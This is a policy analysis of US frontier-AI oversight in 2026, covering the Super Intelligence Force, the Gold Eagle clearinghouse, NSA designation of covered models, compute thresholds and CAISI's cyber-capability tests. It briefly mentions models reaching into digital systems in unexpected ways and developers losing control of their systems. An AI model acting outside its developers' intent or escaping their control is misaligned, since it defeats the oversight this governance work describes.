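At its first meeting, the Force set up three committees and a separate working group on the Accord, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, which drew on a White House account and Clayton's CNBC interview the next morning. The table also lists the study the Force requested from the president's science advisers.

| Group | Who leads it | Main job |
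|---|---|---|
| Accord implementation | Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director | See that the companies carry out the Accord |
| Reporting and response | Michael | Design a system through which laboratories warn the government of incidents |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Coordinate the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies on crime and consumer protection |
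| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Work on risks to essential services such as energy and finance |
| Risk study | Sacks | Assess cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models |

The Accord group filled a gap. El Cronista reported that, as late as 5 October, nothing the White House had released gave the Force any role in enforcing the companies' promises. Clayton told CNBC that the Force had since set out "a protocol and a path" for implementing them. But the group can only ask a company to keep its promises. If a company breaks the law, he said, enforcement will go through the FTC or the Justice Department. The Justice Department has set up its own task force as the main contact with the Force.

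Ferguson is the only one of the four leaders whose committee closely matches his regular powers. He can direct the FTC's staff to investigate a company that misleads consumers. Kupor, by contrast, runs the government's personnel office, which gives him no authority over power stations or banks. He told Curi that his first priority was to gather views from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries. That is useful preparation, but the agencies with expertise and legal powers in those fields will have to do most of the later work.

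The workforce got less attention. Clayton said findings on jobs and economic effects would go to the Department of Labor, and none of the three committees focuses mainly on employment. *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*, a November opinion piece in Mint, calls the Force's focus on threats "a fine starting place" for a government that had until recently done little to oversee the industry.

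Clayton named Sacks to lead a risk study, almost certainly the one that the science advisers are to write. Trump's January 2025 order on their council made his special adviser for AI, then Sacks, one of its two co-chairs. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", but the study is to cover "model control and accountability", the closest the Force's programme comes to addressing the fear that developers could lose control of their own systems.

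The White House also promised that the Force would consult consumer groups, civil liberties advocates and state law enforcement agencies. Trump's announcement had included religious organisations too.

### What the Force had done by early December

The force's first public product was its October warning to AI companies about late notification, and its second was the set of dates that the signatories accepted on 3 December. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, describes these dates as official deadlines for four central goals of a "nonbinding" accord. Besides making the promises about auditors and internal teams, the companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they would introduce controls on the "alignment" of their models, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. According to CNA, the controls are meant to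 stop models from reaching into digital systems in unexpected ways.

These commitments improve on the September text, which had no comparable timetable. An outsider could check whether a company had hired an auditor by 31 December, but it would be much harder to tell whether the auditor was any good or had access to the models that the company uses only internally. The schedule is also awkward for the Force, because an auditor who starts on 31 December will have had about six weeks by 12 February, and the board committees may have met only once. Without an extension, the officials who negotiated the dates will be gone before anyone has much evidence about the results.

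At the same meeting, the officials and companies addressed a scare about cryptography, the mathematics that secures bank transfers and private messages. They repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A group of officials and companies is well suited to this task because the companies know what their models found and government specialists know which systems depend on the affected methods.

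### Is the White House the right place for it?

The main advantage of a White House body is that its members can settle disputes between departments. If Commerce wants to test a model before release and the Pentagon thinks the delay would help China, neither can overrule the other. Wiles can take the disagreement to the president and come back with a decision. Having both camps on the Force may slow this down, and Curi expects competing factions to shape any new rules. However, the departments are more likely to accept a policy that Michael and Bessent have both agreed to than one that either wrote alone.

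The Force has also moved quickly. It adopted a charter 11 days after Trump announced the group, and seven weeks later it had dates from the companies. By then, Congress had still not voted on the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in July. Kupor argues that flexibility matters as much as speed. He told Curi that a regulatory scheme based on "a static set of knowledge" would have unintended consequences, and that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately.

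Kupor is right that Congress would struggle to write good technical standards for models that change every few months. But Congress doesn't have to write them. The FRONTIER Act would leave the details to an official in the Commerce Department who could revise them, and American law works this way for drugs, aircraft and bank capital. So Kupor's argument is a stronger objection to a badly drafted statute than to legislation in general.

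Critics in Congress doubt that the Force will achieve much without legal backing. Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. N1's account of the charter mentions no budget or staff for the Force, so it presumably borrows people from its members' agencies. All four leaders have full-time jobs elsewhere. These arrangements are normal for an interagency body and manageable for a 120-day study, but following up on audits at six companies every year would require permanent staff.

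Clayton's regular job as head of American intelligence raises a different concern. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that he now leads broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The United States has tried to keep intelligence agencies out of domestic affairs since the 1970s, when a Senate investigation found that the CIA and the NSA had spied on American citizens. Frontier developers hold the private conversations of hundreds of millions of people, and some users will worry about these companies working more closely with an intelligence chief.

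There are good reasons to involve Clayton anyway. Foreign spies want model weights, and most of the evidence about their efforts is classified. Clayton also spent most of his career in finance and law, not espionage, so much of the objection concerns the office, which a different person may hold in a year or two. An administration worried about this could let the intelligence director brief the group on threats and have someone else chair it, as CFIUS does.

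Michael's role poses a similar problem. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A company that reports a failure to a committee Michael leads may therefore be reporting it to a senior official of one of its customers. That might lead him to take the report more seriously, but it might also make the company more reluctant to report the failure.

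The Force also has to promote the industry whose risks it studies, because Trump told it to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. Clayton doesn't see much conflict between the two goals. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that a country that falls behind is more exposed to its adversaries. This is plausible for some threats, since the country with the best models may be the first to find and repair flaws in its own software. It is less convincing for accidents inside an American laboratory, where pressure to be first gives people a reason to skip tests.

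The Atomic Energy Commission is a discouraging precedent for such double mandates. From 1954, it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave safety regulation to a separate agency. The parallel is loose because the Force is temporary and grants no licences, but its report will have to advise the president on cases where safety and speed conflict.

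Much also depends on whether the companies police themselves well. According to Curi, Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have legal consequences under securities law that rival traditional oversight. They have a point, because a listed company that tells investors its controls are sound after an auditor has told the board otherwise risks a fraud case. Shareholders can also sue directors. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak, because the board had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. After the Accord, a director of an AI company would find it harder to claim that the board had not been told to monitor the company's models.

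But these laws mainly protect investors. If a model damages a hospital's computers and the developer's share price hardly moves, shareholders have little to sue over, and the hospital has to rely on other law. Unlisted companies also have far fewer duties to disclose what their auditors find. Securities law could make the Accord's promises more credible, but it wouldn't do the job of a safety regulator, which would include protecting people who don't own shares.

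The Force may recommend more than self-policing. Kupor told Curi that one possible outcome was to divide AI regulation among federal agencies, although he thought it was too early to know what the group would advise.

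## How the work is divided among agencies

Dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, the outcome Kupor mentioned, would partly formalise what already happens. At least ten agencies and offices have some knowledge or legal power relevant to frontier developers. But the agencies that know most about dangerous models usually can't order a developer to do anything, and those with that power depend on others for much of the technical knowledge.

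### Who has the expertise and who has the power

| Agency or office | Expertise | Legal power | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Testing frontier models | None over developers; it tests by agreement | No |
| NSA | Hacking, foreign spies and classified threats | Decides which models count as "covered", which creates no duty for the developer | No |
| CISA | Civilian cyber defence and the repair of software flaws | Can give orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to developers | No |
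| Energy Department and its laboratories | Nuclear weapons and radioactive materials | Controls secret information about nuclear weapons | Yes, for nuclear weapons |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Disease and dangerous pathogens | Regulates laboratories that hold certain pathogens | No; the power doesn't cover models |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office | Chips and other sensitive technology | Can require a licence before a technology reaches foreign persons | Partly; it needs others to test the models |
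| FTC | Deceptive and unfair business practices | Can investigate companies and take them to court | Partly; it has little expertise in weapons or hacking |
| Justice Department | Criminal investigation | Can prosecute people and companies | Partly; it usually acts after a crime |
| Treasury | Banks, payments and sanctions | Can freeze the assets of foreign hackers; one of its bureaus supervises national banks | Yes for banks, no for developers |
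| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Cyber policy across the government | None over companies; advises and coordinates | No |

Suppose a new model could help someone make a pathogen more contagious. Scientists at HHS could recognise the danger, and CAISI could help measure it. But HHS doesn't have the authority over software that it has over laboratories. The export-control bureau could stop the developer from offering the model to foreigners, though probably not from selling it to Americans. The FTC could sue if the developer had lied about the model's safety. If the developer had been honest, none of these agencies would clearly have the authority to order it not to release the model.

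Nuclear weapons are the main exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret even if a private person works it out. In 1979, a federal judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, though the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The Energy Department could argue that the same law covers a model that produces weapon designs, but it is hard to predict whether a court would agree.

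Export control has been the strongest of these powers in practice. The administration used it in 2026 to restrict an Anthropic model and later lifted the ban (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

Another group of agencies handles the security of the models themselves. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a national security memorandum on the subject. He told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agencies can share intelligence, run joint tests and offer technical support, but developers can decline the help.

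### The TRAINS Taskforce

The Commerce Department had already tried to bring the specialists together in November 2024, when it set up the TRAINS Taskforce. Its AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the other founding members:

- the Defense Department, including its AI office and the NSA;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
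- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health, the medical research agency within HHS.

The agencies were to test models for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks, and for dangers involving hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional weapons. Each agency would lend specialists and equipment, and together they would design tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises.

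The Institute needed this help because a computer scientist can ask a model how to build a weapon but often can't tell whether the answer is right. In some fields the correct answer is also classified. A nuclear laboratory has people who know the answer and are allowed to discuss it. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the Energy Department's research centres, named two of its researchers who joined the taskforce (PNNL, 2024).

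TRAINS continued after the change of president, unlike the mandatory reporting scheme of the same period. By May 2026, it had participants from more than ten agencies. That month, CAISI announced new testing agreements with developers. Under these, evaluators from other agencies can join CAISI's tests and give feedback through TRAINS, according to NIST (2026). Developers often supply versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so evaluators can see what a thief could do with the weights.

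The design is sensible. One technical agency runs the process and deals with the companies, while the others contribute their expertise. Its weakness is that nobody has to act on the results. If the nuclear specialists found something alarming, they could tell CAISI, and CAISI could tell the developer, but the developer could still release the model.

In June 2026, Trump's Executive Order 14409 added a second arrangement without abolishing the first. It put the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security in charge of a new framework for frontier models and gave NIST, CAISI's parent agency, only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order left unclear which organisations should do technical work such as developing the benchmarks. Developers may therefore have to deal with two sets of government testers with overlapping responsibilities.

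### From software flaw to patch

Section 2(d) of the same order shows more clearly how agencies divide work in practice, because they have already set up a body under it. It required the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is a central office that collects reports of software flaws and helps to get them fixed. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

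AI models have made such flaws much easier to find. *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026), a post by GitLab, which sells security tools, cites a forecast of roughly 66,000 newly catalogued flaws in 2026. In February, the same forecasters had expected 59,000 for the year.

A researcher might use an AI model to find a flaw in the software that controls a town's water pumps. She can report it to Gold Eagle, which checks whether the flaw looks real and whether someone has already reported it. If the report meets the programme's standards, it becomes a case in an older system called VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

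Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE for CISA. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center use it to tell software makers about flaws privately, so that the makers can write patches before criminals learn of the flaws. A White House official told Gold that government and industry engineers would also work together to decide which flaws matter most and fix them.

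Gold Eagle then sends the validated information to software makers, government agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. A water utility, for example, still has to install the patch, and Gold Eagle cannot force it to.

That last step is often slow. GitLab cites a Verizon study in which organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already exploiting, up from 32. Faster handling of reports won't help the town much if its utility takes six weeks to install the fix. The clearinghouse could help most here by telling small operators which patches are urgent and what to do if they can't install them. Several experts who doubted the rest of the project supported this part in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

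### Why the Treasury is in charge

CISA would have been the obvious choice to lead. It already ran the government's main programme for disclosing software flaws, and it had helped coordinate the response in 2021 when attackers exploited Log4j, a logging tool built into a vast number of products. According to CyberScoop, that response took months of work by CISA, private companies and others.

Scott Bessent did much to give the Treasury its role. In April 2026, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of large banks to discuss Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to prepare for attacks using such models. Bessent later helped shape the June order, according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger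 Bessent's AI worries*.

Bessent also clashed with Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director. According to anonymous officials cited in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026), Bessent thought Cairncross was responding too slowly to Mythos, and the two disagreed over who was responsible for what. So the job went to the department whose leader was most impatient to act. There is some sense in choosing this way, since an expert agency that does nothing is no use, but it leaves the arrangement dependent on one person's interest.

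The day after Trump signed the order, Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin why CISA wasn't leading. Mullin answered that the biggest threats from AI involved financial gain, and that CISA would contribute its tools and its own authority while Bessent had separate powers (FedScoop, *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout*, 2026). Bessent argued that banks have the strongest cybersecurity departments and that other industries could learn from them.

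The Treasury has good reasons to take charge of finance. It knows the banks well, and its sanctions can hurt foreign hackers whom American police can't arrest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-13* (2025) records that Biden updated the criteria for those sanctions in January 2025. But these reasons don't explain why the Treasury should lead on water pumps or hospital software, especially when the attacker is a foreign government that wants to cause damage rather than make money.

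Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, made the strongest objection. She told Cybersecurity Dive that this work depends on trust, and that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and working with CISA. The Treasury has neither those relationships nor the job of coordinating repairs.

Banks may hesitate to report security weaknesses if they think their supervisors could see the reports. According to American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, the Treasury has promised banks that the results of their security scans will stay private and away from regulators, which fits awkwardly with a clearinghouse meant to share findings across government. The Treasury also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks.

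CISA does more of the work than the order's wording suggests. It released the Gold Eagle software with the Treasury in August, and VINCE remains its main tool for disclosing flaws. CISA's larger role makes the choice of leader less damaging than the critics feared, but it also means CISA has to do much of the daily work on a project whose priorities another department can set.

### What Gold Eagle has achieved

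The public knows more about how Gold Eagle works than about how many dangerous flaws it has fixed. The White House wouldn't name the participating companies at the launch. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create.

The most immediate problem may be a shortage of people. Moussouris said the CERT Coordination Center didn't have the money for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Software can discard duplicates quickly, but a person often has to understand the flaw, find the right maintainer and persuade them to act. Without more analysts, reports could wait for weeks or months.

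Many flaws will never reach the clearinghouse. Dan Lorenc, the head of the security company Chainguard, expects most researchers to keep reporting to software makers first and to use the government when a flaw needs national coordination. Private alternatives are also growing, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation, and Chainguard's own Athena. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor said the private sector was doing well enough that the government didn't need to step in.

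Stamos and Lorenc both work for companies that sell security products, so they have some interest in a modest government role. Still, it would be odd for the government to duplicate work that companies are already doing well. The government's advantage is knowing which flaws foreign spies are likely to use and which failures would endanger the public.

A central collection of unpatched flaws is also a tempting target for hackers. That risk looked more serious after Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reported that attackers got into some systems at the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in November. The breach isn't necessarily evidence of weak security at the VINCE database, which Carnegie Mellon holds, but it might still make companies less willing to share their secrets.

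Uncertain legal protection is another reason for caution. A 2015 law shields companies from some liability when they share information about cyber threats. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that the law's core protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026, less than three months after the launch. A cautious lawyer might have advised waiting to see whether Congress would renew them.

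### The theory of shared jurisdiction

Overlaps like these are normal in American government. President Barack Obama joked in 2011 that the Interior Department handled salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department handled them in salt water. The average federal law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*.

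Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, offer the standard legal account of overlapping agency authority. They argue that overlap can be useful because agencies bring different knowledge and monitor one another, but becomes harmful when they contradict each other, repeat each other's work or leave gaps. They also argue that merging agencies won't remove these problems, so the government needs better ways to coordinate them. They describe four groups of tools for doing this, each with a drawback.

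The lightest form of coordination is consultation. An agency may ask another for advice by choice or because the law requires it. Stronger versions require the agency to reply publicly, to follow the advice unless it can justify doing otherwise, or to get the other agency's agreement before acting. Weak duties take little effort to meet, but the agency can ignore the advice. Strong ones give the other agency a veto, which also lets it delay action. Trump chose a weak version for the clearinghouse, requiring the Treasury to consult CISA but not to get its consent.

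Agencies can also sign agreements on who will do what and which information they will share. These agreements are quick to write and easy to change, but an agency usually can't enforce them in court, and outsiders may not know they exist. Freeman and Rossi recommend making them more visible. In Gold Eagle's case, many companies are likely to ask who can see a reported flaw and whether the NSA can use it for spying before the maker fixes it. The agencies could answer both questions by publishing an agreement.

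Agencies can go further and write joint rules. In 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency and the highway safety agency issued coordinated standards for cars so that manufacturers wouldn't face conflicting demands on greenhouse gases and fuel economy. Writing joint rules takes a lot of staff time, and each agency has to satisfy its own statute. A joint rule on frontier models would be harder because, as the table shows, most of the agencies with the relevant expertise have no power to make rules for developers.

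The fourth tool is management by the White House, through task forces, policy councils and reviews of agencies' rules. This can work quickly, as the Super Intelligence Force has shown, but it depends on the president's attention and can draw him into a fight with Congress. Freeman and Rossi think it works best when it advances a plan that Congress chose, or at least doesn't conflict with one. By that test, putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse was risky because, as Stamos pointed out, Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness about software flaws.

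Congress can instead require coordination by law, which would make it harder for a president to abandon. Shah (2019), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that this may make it less clear who answers to the president and insulate agencies from his control. That is a real drawback if something goes wrong and each agency blames another. For frontier AI, though, it may be worth accepting, because an arrangement that lasts only as long as one official's enthusiasm isn't very accountable either.

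### How the arrangement compares with good practice

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied what makes cooperation between agencies succeed. Its *Government Performance Management* (2023) recommends eight practices. Agencies should agree on common outcomes, hold each other accountable, bridge their different cultures and keep steady leadership. They should also clarify roles, include the right participants, pool resources and information, and put their agreements in writing.

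The American arrangement does best on the last of these. In his June order, Trump assigned each task to an agency or group, usually with a deadline, and the Super Intelligence Force has a written charter.

Gold Eagle does worse at defining roles. When it launched, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The software release in August, after the launch, clarified only part of this.

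Outcomes and accountability are weak too. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of reports received would be easy to publish but not very informative. It would be better to publish how long serious flaws stay open and how many hospitals and utilities install the patches.

CISA is an obvious omission from the Force's membership. It was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the group, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). CISA's officials can still advise the Force on critical infrastructure, but they will have less say over what it recommends.

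Leadership has also been unsteady. According to Cybernews, Trump fired Cairncross, who had been co-leading the Force's work on the White House Accord, and Kirsten Davies, a former security chief at Unilever, replaced him. Davies has little time to learn the job before the Force reports in February.

Differences in culture are harder to fix. The NSA is used to keeping secrets, while the CERT Coordination Center exists to tell software makers about security flaws in their products. GAO advises agencies, among other things, to agree on common terms. This matters when, for example, two agencies define a serious incident differently.

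Resources may be the biggest weakness. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle would use the government's existing authorities and resources. The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal year 2027 budget. The lead agency can move people from other work, but that work suffers as a result.

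### Staff and security clearances

A better division of labour can't make up for a shortage of specialists. CISA had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, after layoffs, buyouts and resignations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration also ended an important forum for working with industry and froze many of CISA's partnerships with infrastructure operators. Restoring these relationships could take longer than hiring new people.

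In October 2026, CISA published a four-year strategy that gave it 60 days to review its services and 180 days to produce an implementation plan, according to GitLab. The plan is due in late April 2027, more than two months after the Super Intelligence Force's report. The Force could therefore recommend new duties for CISA before CISA has decided which of its current ones it has the resources to keep.

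CAISI is much smaller. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024, far less than a frontier developer spends on training a model. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since its predecessor published its first results in November 2024. That is a respectable output for an organisation of its size, but evaluations vary widely in depth, and demand for them will rise if developers release models more often or Congress makes testing compulsory.

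Agencies have difficulty hiring AI researchers because most federal salaries stop just below $200,000, and a good researcher can earn several times that at a frontier developer. In his June order, Trump told Kupor's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a programme that brings technologists into government, mostly for two-year terms. This should help, though agencies will also need people who stay long enough to learn how their colleagues in other agencies work.

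Security clearance requirements further limit who can do this work. A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, which uses up more than a quarter of a two-year term. Foreign citizens, who include many of the best AI researchers working in the United States, generally can't get one. Since the benchmarks for covered frontier models are classified, an excellent evaluator without a clearance may be unable to work on them.

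Clearances also limit what agencies can tell each other. An NSA analyst may know that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting a particular flaw but be unable to say so to a software maker or a water utility. Someone has to write a version of the warning that is useful but doesn't expose the source. That takes time, and attackers can now use AI to turn some newly disclosed flaws into working attacks within minutes.

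One remedy is to put specialists from several agencies in the same secure building. GAO lists this among the methods agencies have used successfully. A small team of biologists, nuclear scientists and hackers with security clearances could then work for CAISI, the NSA and CISA in turn, instead of each agency trying to hire its own. The team would still need a budget, and the home agencies would have to give up some of their best people.

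## Deciding which models are covered and testing them before release

Government specialists can't examine every new AI model in depth, so someone has to choose which ones they examine. In section 3 of Executive Order 14409, Trump gave that decision to the director of the NSA, General Joshua Rudd, and asked developers to cooperate voluntarily.

### From the benchmark to the trusted partners

Suppose a developer is training a model that turns out to be unusually good at breaking into computers. Under the order, which the White House published in June, the model would go through five steps:

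1. The developer asks the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. It can ask while the model is still under development.
2. Officials measure the model's advanced cyber capabilities on a classified benchmark, which is a standard set of tests. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA are jointly responsible for the benchmark and for the threshold at which a model becomes covered.
3. The NSA's director decides whether the model is covered. He has to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
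4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The partners get the model early so they can strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have a similar tool. A power company, for example, could use it to search its own software for flaws.

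The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves, so ordinary customers could wait much longer than a month. A model that a company keeps for its own staff may never go through the last two steps, because the government's access is tied to a planned release.

Trump also didn't say what happens if the tests go badly. Officials can ask the developer to wait or to add safeguards, but the section doesn't let them require either. He ruled out using it to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. The legal site Just Security pointed out that he would have needed a statute for that anyway. Developers can still cite the clause if officials later treat the review as compulsory.

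The order gives a developer no way to appeal its designation. The developer might not learn the reasons for it either, because officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". This may not matter much for now, since being covered creates no legal duty, but it would matter a great deal if Congress or a later president attached duties to the same list.

### How the May draft became the June order

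Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences between that draft and the order he signed on 2 June.

The first was how long the government would have access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, some industry officials had pushed for 14, and Trump settled on 30. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Leading developers release new models every few months, so a 90-day wait could have used up much of the time a model was ahead of its rivals.

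The Congressional Research Service warned that the shorter review period might not be long enough to identify some risks. Automated hacking tests can finish well within a month, but it may take longer to work out why a model behaved strangely in one of them.

The second change gave Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a formal place in a process that three other departments run. The draft would have had the lead agencies consult the director of NIST directly, but the signed order has them consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through that director. This may be ordinary protocol, since NIST is part of the Commerce Department.

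Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, considered the shorter window a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because the rest of the order was practically the same. A commentator quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* agreed that little had changed and called the order a mistake that would make licensing easier to introduce later.

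People who want stronger rules also welcomed the use of a government benchmark for dangerous abilities. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that such a benchmark is a sounder basis for reviewing models than the amount of computation used in training, which Biden's 2023 order mainly relied on.

### Counting computation or testing ability

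Lawmakers in California and the European Union also based thresholds on training computation. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same general threshold that Biden used. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its provider.

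A developer can estimate the figure for a planned model with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (the weights that training adjusts) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer does one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, then about four more operations to work out how to adjust the parameter.

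For a model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵

| Rule | What officials measure | Threshold | Is the example model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training computation | 10²⁵ operations | Yes, at 2.4 times the threshold |
| California's SB 53 | Training computation | 10²⁶ operations | No, at about a quarter of the threshold |
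| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training computation | 10²⁶ operations for most models | No, at about a quarter of the threshold |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Classified | It depends on how well the model hacks |

With the same data, the developer would need a model of about 830 billion parameters to reach the American threshold. The formula is only an approximation. For the many models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only those. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. California counts that computation as well as the initial training.

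The main advantage of counting operations is that a developer knows before training whether a rule will apply, so it can budget for the duties. Understanding the threshold doesn't require a security clearance, and officials can check the developer's figure against the chips it used.

But computation is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given skill fell by half every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years, about as many as the example model. The example model's developer could then match the hacking skills of today's larger model while staying well below the American threshold.

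A capability test avoids this problem by measuring the skill itself, but it has other difficulties, as a rare set of published results shows. In July 2026, CAISI and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

In the first test, the model had to break into a simulated company network through a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the most capable models in earlier tests.

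In the second test, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never produced one, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 would count as dangerous if officials required only one complete break-in, but not if they required success in most attempts or relied mainly on the browser test. The evaluators limited each attempt on the network to 100 million tokens, and a higher limit might have produced more successes. The network had no human defenders and contained a planted route for attackers, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company.

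These choices require judgement, and the NSA's are secret. Another drawback is that testing can't start until a model exists. By then the developer has paid to build it, and its staff may already be using it.

Combining the two methods would make sense, with governments using computation to decide which models to test and the test results to decide which ones get special treatment. The European law already does this to some extent. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can argue that it lacks the relevant capabilities, and the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these providers, can designate a model below the threshold. In the United States, where developers now decide when to ask for testing, officials could ask them to submit every model above a published computing threshold.

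### What CAISI tests and what it publishes

CAISI has been testing models since before the NSA's scheme existed. Its predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

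These agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and carry out joint research. Some of this work can take place in classified facilities. CAISI's evaluations up to then numbered more than 40 and included some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement doesn't name the models or say what developers changed as a result, so the total is better evidence of how much testing CAISI did than of how much safer the models became.

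The agreements don't require much openness. The Congressional Research Service noted that the original ones made no provision for telling the public about the tests. CAISI's predecessor did publish some results with its British counterpart in late 2024, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, CAISI's main published evaluations have been of Chinese models:

- DeepSeek's models, in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they were behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption.
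- DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put it about eight months behind the frontier.
- GLM-5.2, which the company Z.ai released in June 2026. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison.
- Kimi K3, in July 2026.

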